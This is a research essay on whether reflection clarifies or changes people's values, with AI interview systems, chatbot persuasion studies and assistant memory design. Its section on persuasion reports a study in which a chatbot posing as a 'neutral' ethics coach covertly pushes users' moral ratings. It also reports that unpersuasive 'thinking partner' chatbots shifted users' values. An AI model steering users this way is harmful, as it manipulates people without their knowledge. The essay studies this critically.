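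This answer works well for the posters, since a woman choosing a picture for her wall can look at it without analyzing her reasons. It works less well for the college courses, because choosing what to study seems to deserve careful thought, yet giving reasons led people away from the better-rated options there too. Nothing in the poster study suggests that the women who gave reasons noticed anything going wrong, and someone can't stop at the right moment unless she can recognize it. Emotional fit may be the most practical sign, but it can take months to show.

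Tiberius's standard also concerns which values are good for a person to live by, and a person may hold a value that is her own but not good for her. The law student may insist that the law is her calling, and we might think she is mistaken but still hesitate to record a different answer on her behalf.

### Reasons that misreport causes

Lisa Bortolotti's defence of reflection in *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving* focuses on giving reasons. She distinguishes owning a thought, which only means recognizing it as one's own, from being its author. Some people with psychosis lack even ownership of some thoughts, which they believe someone else has put in their heads. A person is the author of an attitude if she forms or defends it for what she takes to be her best reasons. It is hardly up to her whether she believes that there are two roundabouts on her way to work, but she can make up her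 mind about whether rich countries should cancel poor countries' debts.

The philosopher Richard Moran argued in 2001 that making up one's mind in this way is a source of self-knowledge. On his view, if someone decides, for reasons, that the debts should go, she knows what she believes without studying her own behaviour. Krista Lawlor replied in 2003 with evidence from psychology. In a 1980 experiment by Clive Seligman and colleagues, people who were dating completed sentences beginning either "I date X because" or "I date X in order to". The second version invites more calculating reasons, and those who got it felt less positive about their partners and were less likely to expect marriage. They didn't seem to realize the wording had influenced them. In a related study from 1984, people who had analysed their reasons were worse at predicting the future of their relationships. Lawlor concluded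 that the participants had given reasons for their attitudes without knowing their own minds.

Bortolotti thinks this asks too much of self-knowledge. The people in Seligman's experiment reasoned badly, because they relied on whatever the questions brought to mind and ignored the rest of what they knew. But if someone really believed at that moment that her relationship would fail, she was right to say so, even if she believed something else a week later. She also didn't need to know what had caused the belief. Bortolotti remarks that if self-knowledge required that, we would all need training in scientific psychology.

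Bortolotti also argues that reasons can be useful even when they get the causes wrong. Suppose a man stays in the pub until closing time because, without realizing it, he craves his friends' approval. When asked, he says he is enjoying the evening. If he means it, he has given himself a reason he can stand behind and has perhaps formed a second intention based on it. Giving reasons can make people more aware of an attitude and help them see how it fits or clashes with their others, so that they can revise one of them. Bortolotti points to cognitive behavioural therapy, where this helps people even though they don't know how their attitudes arose. Excuses differ because the person isn't giving what he takes to be his best reasons. The man would be making an excuse if he knew he should have gone home before an important interview, and the next morning talked about how rarely he sees his friends.

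This is convincing as a reply to Lawlor, but the people who defended a switched political answer seem to have been giving their best reasons too. By Bortolotti's standard, they could count as having authored a view that originated in a trick. Connecting a false attitude to other attitudes may also be what makes it last. Perhaps we should accept that such a person holds the view and knows that she holds it. But she could know what she thinks now without having come to think it in a way that entitles others to act on it later.

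### Making a preference legitimately

We need an answer to that question because reflection often creates preferences, and it would be odd to dismiss them all. Suppose the woman near the wind farm has never had to weigh an unspoiled view against cheaper electricity, so nothing in her past settles how much of one she would give up for the other. If the council needs an answer, her mood could decide it, or the wording of the form, or an hour spent weighing things she already cares about. The answer she reaches after that hour has the best claim to be her own, even if a different hour might have led her to a different one.

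People acquire most of their tastes and commitments in ways that could have gone differently. If a player's love of chess began when an aunt gave her a board, we don't normally doubt that it is her own. So the fact that reflection produced a preference isn't enough to discredit it.

This argument works best when the person had no settled view. It gives much less support to replacing a view she had already thought through, since her earlier reflection also counts. A manipulator could also claim that he was only helping her make up her mind. Three conditions would help distinguish such help from manipulation.

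The first is accurate information about the world and about herself. The people whose answers were switched lacked this, because they were wrong about what they had said.

The second condition is that the procedure would have let her reach a different conclusion if she had weighed things differently. The exercise in arguing for benevolence fails this condition, although its effect lasted four weeks. One way to test for this openness is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the arguments or the first words of a sentence. When Seligman and colleagues did this, people's answers changed, so the wording had partly determined them. Carlsmith discusses a similar warning sign, that a method of persuasion would have worked equally well for any message. But he notes that a child becomes attached to whichever town she grows up in, and we don't usually think her attachment is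 fake. Failing this test is therefore a reason to suspect manipulation, but it doesn't prove it.

The third condition is that she endorses the view after the prompt has gone and she knows how she came to hold it. An ordinary follow-up measures only whether she still holds it. Strandberg and colleagues told most participants about the switched answers only after the final questionnaire, so the ratings a week later came from people who still didn't know. Asking them again after they had time to absorb the news would have been a better test of whether the new views were their own. Some might have kept those views because they found that the reasons they had improvised were good. The same check would be useful after conversations with persuasive chatbots, which can also have a lasting effect on people's views.

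### Where the conditions conflict

People forget, so a view they endorse later may not be one they endorse with full information. A participant in a deliberative poll may know a great deal about immigration on Sunday evening and very little the following summer. If we wait until the prompt is gone, we ask her when she is less informed, but reminding her of the facts first brings back part of the prompt. A short, neutral summary is a reasonable compromise, though as Velleman's objection implies, someone has to decide what counts as neutral.

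Information can also reduce openness. A film of advanced dementia shows people something a paragraph can't, and it may make one kind of care almost unthinkable to them. But it isn't a sign of bias if most people reach the same conclusion after learning an important fact, so we can't judge openness by how varied the answers are.

Openness and endorsement can also conflict. Some commitments are valuable partly because people stop reconsidering them. A man who reviewed balanced arguments for and against his marriage every month would be open to other conclusions, but he might have trouble staying committed to the marriage, which would be a loss on Tiberius's account.

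These conflicts are hardest to resolve when nobody can ask the person again. If she can still answer, she can consider both her informed view and her later one, learn how each came about, and say which she wants to stand. If she has lost the ability to decide, those acting for her have to choose between the view she gave when she was best informed and the one she held longest.

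## 2023 to 2026: AI systems that prompt people to reflect on their values

Some AI systems now interview people about what they want and use the conversation to predict or guide later decisions. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses each question based on the conversation so far. The transcript or a summary of it then becomes a record of the person's values. The interview is also a form of guided reflection, so it could change the values it records.

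### Interviews that end in a record

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 interview people for five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some answered open questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, and others judged cases that GPT-4 made up. One participant approved of stealing bread for a starving child, but not if the reason was that the shop was closed, since that would mean damaging the shop.

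Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate how likely each person was to say yes. For comparison, other people wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. Among the 388 participants, GPT-4 predicted answers better from interviews than from paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, though not all of these differences were reliable. The paragraphs sometimes misled the model. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

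Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. They compared the share of people who said yes to each test question after an interview with the share who did so after writing a paragraph, and saw no shift. This makes a large push in one direction unlikely, but individual changes in opposite directions could have canceled out. The comparison group had also just put their preferences into words, so the check would miss any change that both exercises caused. And with only 20 to 30 people writing paragraphs on each subject, the share for a single question could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

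Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used interviews to collect values for training AI systems. Their chatbot asks participants how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If a participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It then writes a "values card" that lists what the participant paid attention to, leaving out anything that matters only as a means to something else. For a participant choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, the card would leave out whether the restaurant is open but could include whether it allows the intimacy they value.

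A participant can edit the card until she is satisfied. Participants then read stories, written by GPT-4, about imaginary people who move from one value to another, and say whether each person has become wiser. When most participants agree that the person has, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second. Klingefjord and colleagues call the result a moral graph. Their trial with 500 Americans produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows.

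About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and many said afterwards that they had a better idea of what mattered to them. These reports are weak evidence of accuracy, because people in the choice blindness experiments often accepted reversed answers as their own.

The stories are a bigger concern because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 also write stories in which people move from the second value back to the first. If participants see both changes as gains in wisdom, their answers depend more on the storytelling than on the values.

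### Teaching a system what "respectful" means

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) starts from the premise that people construct their preferences when a situation is new to them. Blair, Larson and Law therefore designed their system to help people form preferences as well as report them.

In their first study, 21 participants taught the system what they meant by "respectful". They watched short episodes on a simulated farm, where four computer-controlled characters each owned a quarter of the land. One of them, coloured blue, earned points for picking apples but none for picking up garbage. The dialogue went as follows:

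1. The system grouped similar episodes and chose a typical one from each group. The participant said whether the blue character had behaved respectfully in it, and why.
2. A language model proposed which features were driving her judgments, such as whether the character stayed on its own land. It also suggested features she could consider instead.
3. She explained whether each feature mattered to her. If this changed her idea of respect, she could go back and revise her earlier judgments, as seven of the 21 participants did.
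4. The model estimated how she would judge other episodes and asked her about the one it was least sure of.
5. The whole conversation then became the basis on which a language model predicted her later judgments.

In the fourth step, the system calculates uncertainty as 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers. If the model predicts a 55% chance that she will call an episode respectful and a 45% chance that she won't, its uncertainty is 0.9. If the chances for another episode are 95% and 5%, its uncertainty is 0.1. The system would ask her about the first episode because her answer would provide more information.

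The dialogue took about 16 minutes on average. Participants then labelled 50 episodes as respectful or not, and the researchers tested the system's predictions on 20 that it had not used. The predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a version given participants' judgments and explanations but not the reflective dialogue. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing would score 50%.

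In a second study, nine participants decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The system predicted 65% of their decisions with the dialogue and 53% without it. Across the 30 participants in the two studies, reflection seemed to improve accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, though the 12-point estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4 to 27). A simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached 79% in the driverless-car study, so a system with that many examples may not need a dialogue. In the farm study, however, the same approach reached only 59%.

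### Why labels from the same session can't settle the matter

These gains do not show that reflection clarified anyone's preferences. Participants labelled the episodes after the dialogue, and the researchers compared both sets of predictions with those labels. If the dialogue had changed people's judgments, the version of the system that could read it would have had an advantage for that reason alone.

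Suppose a participant at first judges the blue character only on whether it stays on its own land. The model asks whether picking up garbage matters too. She hadn't thought of that, agrees that it does, and labels the episodes accordingly. The version given the dialogue correctly predicts 80% of her labels, and the version without it predicts 65%. That day's 15-point gain is the same whether or not her new view lasts. If she still cares about garbage a month later, the dialogue helped her work out a lasting view. If she has gone back to thinking only about land, the dialogue shifted her view temporarily, and the version without it may now predict her judgments better.

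Something like this may well have happened, because five participants in the farm study revised their idea of respect after seeing the system's suggestions. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask people to label episodes again after a delay and compare them with people who had explained their judgments without seeing suggestions.

Blair and colleagues also found that participants disagreed a lot about respect. Participants relied on 12 different features between them, and only one pair used the same set. The researchers attribute this to real differences in values rather than noise. They are probably right in part, since networks trained on one person's labels predicted that person's labels better than a network trained on everyone's. But they did not measure how often participants would disagree with their own earlier labels, as people in the kidney study sometimes did.

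### Questions that draw out different thoughts

An assistant that only asks questions still influences what people think about. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to change jobs or have a child. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then answered an assistant's questions for at least ten turns.

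The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two assistants. Both used the same language model and were designed to broaden and deepen people's thinking without giving advice. Reflecti-Mate also tracked how much each person had said about feelings, outside circumstances and past experience, then asked about whatever they had neglected. It might ask what emotions came up when they thought about deciding.

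People who talked to the simpler assistant used more analytical language than before, whatever style they had started with. Those who talked to Reflecti-Mate showed no reliable increase. The increase with the simpler assistant resembles the effect Wilson was concerned about, in which asking people for reasons draws their attention to whatever is easiest to explain. An assistant that keeps asking people to elaborate may have the same effect, even if no one intends it.

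Tarvirdians and colleagues also report that the simpler assistant weakened people's original style of thinking. Among the people who had used the most intuitive language, such language fell by 1.60 standard deviations with the simpler assistant, but it fell by 1.86 with Reflecti-Mate, so the simpler assistant was not the cause. The researchers had grouped people by their first answers, and extreme first answers tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

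Tarvirdians and colleagues measured the words people used but did not require them to make a decision, leaving the effects on decisions to longer studies. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, by Rahman and colleagues, mentions similar assistants that question people about their investments or challenge the reasoning of people who label data.

### Three chatbots with no instructions to persuade

Rahman and colleagues tested whether such conversations change the values people report. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Three groups talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and a control group read a fixed text the researchers compiled from the three models' output.

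Each session had three rounds. In each round, participants read a different dilemma from a real online post, wrote at least 30 words of advice and completed a values questionnaire. Every dilemma set someone's own interests against obligations to other people. One poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying with their partner. Another, aged 18, wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation.

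The researchers split a standard 57-item questionnaire into three sets of 19 so that nobody saw the same item twice, and they varied the order of the sets. Each item described a person with a particular aim, and participants rated how much that person was like them, from 1 to 6.

Only the second round differed between groups. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" without promoting any value, recommending an action or settling the dilemma. Participants in the chatbot group sent at least five messages or talked until they reached a ten-minute limit. The control group read about 350 words restating the considerations already in the dilemma. The controls also read about the dilemma and wrote advice, so the experiment compares conversation with reading rather than reflection with no reflection.

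The main outcome was a score for how much weight people gave to personal rather than social values:

score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Openness covers independence, novelty and pleasure, and self-enhancement covers power and success. Conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence is the concern for others described earlier. Each category is weighted by its number of questionnaire items. Suppose someone averages 4.2 on openness, 3.5 on self-enhancement, 4.0 on conservation and 4.8 on self-transcendence. Her personal values average 3.9 and her social values 4.4, so she scores −0.5. If her self-enhancement rose by one point, her score would rise by 0.43.

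All four groups started on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. Compared with the control group, scores after the second round had risen by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) with ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 points (0.37) with Gemini. These effects are about the size that earlier researchers obtained from exercises designed to change values.

Most of the shift came from people rating self-enhancement higher. Their ratings of their concern for others barely changed.

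### How completely the shift faded

In the third round, everyone advised a new person without AI help. The differences from the control group were now between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was reliable. This round took about six minutes, so the shift faded quickly.

The gap between the chatbot groups and the control group closed because scores in the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group's score rose by 0.11. About a third of the apparent fading therefore came from the control group, who had never talked to a chatbot. Judging from the paper's significance tests, each final difference could be off by about 0.26 points. The fall in the chatbot groups was reliable, but any one of those groups could have kept a shift of 0.2 points, about half the original.

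The third round also used a new dilemma. The shift may have worn off with time, or people may have attended to different values because they were now thinking about someone else's problem. If Rahman and colleagues had asked participants about the second dilemma again, some of the shift might have reappeared.

The researchers suggest that the three chatbots pushed people in a similar direction because commercial language models tend to express the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The people who posted the dilemmas were asking for help with their own lives, so a chatbot that took their side would naturally talk about their ambitions. The conversations also made the second round nearly four minutes longer than the control group's, and the extra time to think could explain some of the shift.

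Participants' advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversations than the dilemma and the chatbot they had used would explain. But their ratings of a chatbot did not reliably predict how far their values moved, so asking users whether they liked a conversation can't rule out a shift in their values.

These results may not apply to people's own decisions. Participants were advising strangers, and someone discussing her own marriage or job might talk for longer and be more affected, or have firmer views and be less affected. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it didn't measure how values would change after a week, or after months of such conversations. But it shows that a system could record a temporary shift in values even when its designers have told it not to persuade anyone.

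### A persuader that presents itself as neutral

Other researchers have deliberately used chatbots to change people's minds. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one event, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After rating each event, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the event again. Four of the conversations were about the event, and four were about harmless topics such as cats and dogs.

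Participants didn't know that the chatbot was trying to change their ratings of the four events it discussed. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". It asked open questions, acknowledged people's reasons and never stated its goal, so a user might have found it hard to distinguish from a real reflective assistant. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the chatbot that discussed cats and dogs.

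Forty-seven people rated the events again 14 to 16 days later. The table shows their average ratings.

| Events | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot discussed something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the chatbot's direction and seem to have stayed there. But the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate again, even without persuasion. The average first rating across all events was about 6.1. If ratings two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.5, events first rated 7.48 would be expected to average about 6.8 the second time, and events first rated 3.19 about 4.6. Teng and colleagues observed almost exactly these averages. If the actual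 correlation is higher, as it may be, this effect would explain less of the change.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the comparison events that people had first rated above 5 from those they had rated below 5. Ratings of neither set changed reliably over the five minutes, which is good evidence that the chatbot caused the immediate shift. But by two weeks, ratings of the higher set had fallen reliably. Perhaps people could remember their first rating after five minutes but not after two weeks.

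Ratings of the events the chatbot had argued about held steady over the same two weeks, so the researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the conversation could have just sped up a change that would have happened anyway. If someone's rating of one event drops from 8 to 7 after the conversation and stays there, while her rating of a similar, undiscussed event drifts from 8 to 7 over the two weeks, the chatbot made no lasting difference. A direct test would compare the final ratings of discussed and undiscussed events that started at the same level.

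Even the immediate shift may not be entirely due to persuasion. A balanced discussion could also make people more moderate, and no group discussed the same events with an impartial chatbot. The researchers could test this by having the chatbot push some ratings away from the middle.

The paper's title refers to moral values, but the participants rated particular events, so what changed were their attitudes, as this report uses the term. Those attitudes did not all change together. On Teng and colleagues' overall measure, the chatbot had a small initial effect on how much punishment people thought was deserved, but no reliable effect two weeks later.

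### Conspiracy beliefs

Some directed conversations seem to have lasting effects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Nieman Lab reports that 2,190 people took part, that their belief in it fell by 20% on average, and that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

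*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two later experiments with 2,193 American adults, in which the researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time to find out why such conversations work. Belief still fell when participants knew in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. A single message tailored to the person's reasons also lowered belief, so the effect did not require a conversation. The effect weakened greatly only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts or arguments.

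Explaining a belief can reveal gaps in it, so asking people to explain their evidence before the first rating might have affected the results. However, the reduction remained when some people gave the first rating before explaining their evidence. This check addresses a problem raised by the dating study, in which the questions themselves may have changed people's attitudes.

In another version, the model had instructions to inform people rather than persuade them, but their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell. The facts it gave counted against the theory, so the conversation remained one-sided. An instruction not to persuade therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral conversation, which may also help explain Rahman and colleagues' results with thinking partners.

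### Why some changes might last longer

The different delays before measurement can't explain why the conspiracy results lasted and the shift in values faded. If every change wore off at the same rate, the shift in values should have been better preserved, because it was measured only minutes later.

What people learned probably matters more. Someone who believes that officials faked the moon landing may give up the belief after learning how the astronauts' photographs were taken. She can remember the explanation, or at least that there was one, and she has no reason to return to her old view unless she doubts the explanation. A conversation about whether to move cities for a job doesn't usually teach people anything comparable about how important success is. It may simply make them think about success until the next problem makes them think about something else.

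The researchers also asked different questions. Costello and colleagues asked again about the same belief, and Teng and colleagues about the same events, while Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma. Seeing a statement again could remind people of the arguments they had heard about it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, nothing in the final round referred to the earlier conversation.

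Larger changes are also easier to detect after they have partly worn off. If 40% of every shift remained, the 0.38-point shift with Claude would shrink to 0.15 points, too small to detect reliably with groups of 50 people. The conspiracy study started with much larger effects, of roughly 0.8 and 1.15 standard deviations, and had far more participants. It could also have been easier to find a difference from the control group in that study if the control conversations were unrelated to the belief, as in the 2026 experiments. Rahman and colleagues' control group had just read about the same dilemma.

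Changes in general values do not always fade. Arieli and colleagues' half-hour exercise in arguing for benevolence still had an effect four weeks later, although no new fact could settle how much students should care about benevolence. This result comes closest to showing that steering people toward a value can itself make a change last, but the exercise also took longer and required more effort than a short chat.

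To isolate the effect of direction, researchers would need to have people discuss the same problem with either a directed chatbot or an impartial one, then ask both groups the same questions weeks later. Comparing them with a third group that only answered the questions would show what reflection itself had changed. None of the studies of reflective assistants described here includes both this third group and a follow-up on another day, so they can't show whether people's answers became steadier.

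## What a system should record after prompting reflection

Companies already store people's preferences without this kind of evidence. A stored preference usually starts as a passing remark in ordinary conversation. Someone mentions that she is vegetarian or hates crowded bars, and an assistant acts on it weeks later.

### What assistants store in late 2026

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A background process combines this material into a summary, which it rewrites as circumstances change. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that she went. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves separate topics during a chat. The assistant from Mistral, a French AI company, stores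 only what users state explicitly, not inferences, according to *What is the Memories feature?*

These records matter more now that assistants act for people. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that can act on details someone mentioned only once. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, start with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to *Getting started with your dot*. The company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they learn what matters to users and find ways to help before anyone asks.

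Users can inspect and correct much of what these systems store. ChatGPT users can read the memory summary and type in corrections, although OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out and that the sources listed under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude users can open, edit or delete each topic, and a correction applies to every later conversation. Gemini usually labels answers that used saved information, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

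These controls work well for facts. If Claude has the wrong name for a user's employer, she will notice and fix it. She may not notice a mistake about her values, since people in the choice blindness experiments often accepted reversed versions of their own answers. Even an exact record of what she said could capture a view that lasted only an afternoon. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT uses what people have told it, follows their preferences and accounts for the passage of time. An assistant could do well on these tests while following a preference that its own questions had briefly created.

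### Whether to ask before reflection

If an assistant spends an hour helping the woman near the wind farm think about energy without first asking for her rating, it will have nothing to compare her later answer with, and her earlier view may be lost.

But asking first can affect what she says later. Hauser and colleagues found signs that people who described their preferences too early later had trouble describing them well. Rahman and colleagues also cite research in which asking people about their values was enough to change those values. Both findings are reasons not to open with "What matters most to you?"

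A single rating may do less harm than a description, because it gives her no phrase to repeat, but that is a guess. The assistant could instead look at what she said before the subject came up. This takes none of her time, but a complaint about her electricity bill isn't an opinion about wind farms, and an assistant that treats it as one will be recording its own inference.

A sensible default is to skip the opening description and start with a realistic choice. Asking for a rating first is worthwhile when losing a person's earlier view would be serious, as with instructions about medical care.

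### What to ask about

The wording of a prompt affects which parts of a person's experience she uses. The table compares four kinds.

| Prompt | What supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you want this? | Reasons can expose conflicts between views and help people defend a value | Can favour whatever is easy to put into words, especially on unfamiliar subjects |
| How do you feel about it? | Attitudes predicted behaviour better afterwards in several studies | Can leave out practical facts, such as what an option costs |
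| When have you faced something like this? | Ties the answer to real events | A recent or vivid event can dominate |
| Which of these would you choose? | Later descriptions better predicted what people would consider one to three weeks on | Takes longer, and someone else picks the options |

Asking people to make concrete choices has the best evidence of a lasting benefit, and it makes them face trade-offs that a general question leaves out. Almost everyone will say that privacy is important, but an assistant learns more by asking someone whether they would let it read all their email to save ten minutes a day. In the experiments by Hauser and colleagues, the choices had to be challenging enough to make people reflect, so a few easy questions may not have the same effect.

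No experiment has compared all four prompts on the same people's values, so the ranking is tentative. The prompt about past experiences has the least direct support. Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot asked about past experiences, but it also asked other kinds of questions in the same interviews.

Asking why is still useful when two of her choices conflict. If she would share her email but not her location, her explanation may show that she worries about being followed rather than about having her email read. The assistant should record that explanation alongside her choices, not in place of them, because it may be less accurate.

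### Who supplies the considerations

If the woman thinks of every consideration herself, the assistant can't introduce any, but her answer will depend on what comes to mind that day. A language model can suggest things she has missed, but it may also sway her, as Blair and colleagues' system seems to have swayed some users.

A model is also likely to influence everyone in a similar way. Rahman and colleagues compared the replies that different people received from the same model about the same dilemma. The replies averaged between 0.88 and 0.90 on a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, while people's own messages averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Some of this gap may exist because people's messages were short and varied in purpose. But if a model tends to emphasize ambition over family, it will probably do so with most of its users. Averaging across users would not remove this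 error, although it does cancel out errors that differ from person to person.

Deliberative polls handle the problem by having people with opposing views check the briefing. That is practical for an election or a common medical decision, but not for every topic someone might discuss with an assistant.

If a checked list of considerations exists, the assistant could let her name her own first, then show her, in random order, the ones she missed. Randomizing the order lets researchers measure its effects across many users, though it doesn't protect her from them. If there is no list, the assistant can ask her what someone who disagreed with her would care about. She might give a weak version of the other side, but the content would be hers. In both cases, the record should show which considerations she raised and which the assistant raised.

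### How long to wait before asking again

The shifts in the earlier studies lasted from a few minutes to several months, so no single delay is right for every question. Suppose half of any temporary push fades each week. A one-point push would be down to 0.5 points after a week and about 0.06 after four. Waiting another two months would remove little more, but the user might change jobs, fall ill or learn something new in that time, and the assistant could mistake a real change for the push wearing off. A delay of a few weeks seems a reasonable starting point for values that an assistant will use for years. A company should adjust it after measuring how quickly the effects of its own prompts fade.

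When the assistant asks again, it should use the same wording, without repeating the arguments or showing her the old answer, because she might simply agree with it. Once she has replied, it can show her both answers, explain what came before each, and ask which one she wants it to use.

An assistant can ask this during ordinary use, which is easier than tracking down participants, as a researcher must. Until it asks, it should treat the first answer as provisional and check with the user before doing anything important that depends on it.

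### What to store when answers differ

The woman rated the wind farm 4, then 7 after an hour of reflection, then 5 a month later. An assistant that kept only the latest answer would now store 5. Keeping only the latest answer is right for her travel plans, because the old plan is wrong once the trip is over. It is less reliable for her opinions, because the assistant would have stored 7 for a month, and each new answer would include all the random variation from the day she gave it.

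Averaging the three answers gives 5.3. If her answers vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2, an average of three has a standard deviation of about 1.2. But if something temporarily raised the 7, a third of that increase remains in the average, and if she has changed her mind for good, the average still includes a view she has given up. It can also describe a view she never had. Someone who answers 0 when she thinks about birds and 10 when she thinks about heating bills is torn, but an average of 5 would make her look indifferent.

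The assistant could instead keep each answer with its date and what preceded it.

| Date | What came just before | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | No prompt | 4 |
| 3 March | An hour reading both sides and writing down what mattered | 7 |
| 3 April | No prompt | 5 |

The assistant can find the latest answer or calculate the average from these entries, but it couldn't recover the entries from a single number. It can also use different answers for different purposes. To predict what she will say next month, it might average the two unprompted answers, giving 4.5. If the council wants to know what residents think after hearing both sides, the 7 is more relevant.

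The assistant can use the uncertainty range to decide when to ask her. With the same day-to-day variation, the average of two answers has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a 95% range around 4.5 runs from roughly 2 to 7. Where her view lies in that range matters little if the assistant is choosing local news for her. But it should check with her before signing a petition for the wind farm in her name, because the range includes both support and opposition. The range accounts only for day-to-day variation, so the assistant should treat its width as a minimum.

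The technology site Thurrott quotes a statement that ChatGPT's older saved memories could contradict one another. Two conflicting ratings can both accurately report what someone thought at the time, whereas if two facts conflict, one is usually wrong or out of date. A system that combines conflicting ratings into one statement loses the evidence that the person is unsure. On some plans, ChatGPT keeps a version history of saved memories, which could preserve some of this evidence, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes storing a range of uncertainty for a preference.

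Storing answers with their dates reduces privacy, because the record reveals how someone's views developed and what influenced them. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't store topics such as health, politics or religious beliefs by default, but these are often the subjects on which people's values matter most. Someone who wants a careful record of their values on these subjects has to let the company keep more sensitive information.

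Withdrawing a view can also be hard. Deleting a conversation with Claude doesn't remove the memories made from it. If someone turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it on again, it may create new memories from her old chats. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini learned from a connected app to both delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app. A system that keeps dated answers should let people delete an answer along with everything derived from it.

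### Separating reflection from having already answered

Some of these choices depend on knowing whether a change came from reflection or from answering the earlier question. A four-group experiment, called a Solomon design, can separate the two effects. Researchers randomly decide whether each person answers a question at the start and, separately, whether she reflects. Everyone then answers the same final question. The averages below are invented.

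| | Did not reflect | Reflected |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked first | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Asked first | 5.2 | 5.7 |

Reflection raises the average by one point among people who had not already answered, but by only half a point among those who had. Perhaps stating a view made them hold on to it. Being asked also raises the average by 0.2 points without any reflection.

An experiment with only the bottom row would show the half-point effect, and a company might wrongly assume that it applied to users who reflect without answering first. A before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of reflection. If the people who were asked first and then reflected had started at 5.0, they would seem to have moved 0.7 points because of reflection, although 0.2 of that came from being asked. Rahman and colleagues measured everyone's values before the conversations, so their experiment can't show the effect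 of the first questionnaire.

If all four groups were asked again a month later, comparing their averages would show how much of the shift persisted. Comparing how far each person's answer had moved since the final question of the first session would show whether people who reflected had become steadier.

The main drawback is that the experiment needs many participants. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 2, researchers would need about 500 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting that reflection worked differently in the two rows. Few universities could easily run a study of 2,000 people with a follow-up, but OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory serves hundreds of millions. Participants should consent first, because the experiment may change what they value.

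### One person and 150 people

A company could run that experiment and still not know what happened to any particular user. Suppose a person's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, even when her view hasn't changed. The difference between two of her answers includes the noise from both, so its standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71.

If her answer rises by 0.4 points after a conversation, the assistant can conclude almost nothing, because her two answers would differ by at least that much about 57% of the time even with no real change. A difference would have to reach about 1.4 points to be unusual.

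Suppose that 150 people move by an average of 0.4 points. A change of that size can't be distinguished from noise in her case, but it is clear evidence of a shift in the group. The standard error of the average is 0.71/√150, or about 0.06, so the change is nearly seven times its standard error. Even compared with a control group of 50 people whose average didn't change, it is about three and a half times the standard error of the difference.

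These numbers are realistic. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots shifted average scores by 0.31 to 0.43 points, while individual scores changed between rounds with a standard deviation of about 0.66 points, judging from the precision of their estimates. The 0.66 includes both noise and real differences in how people responded.

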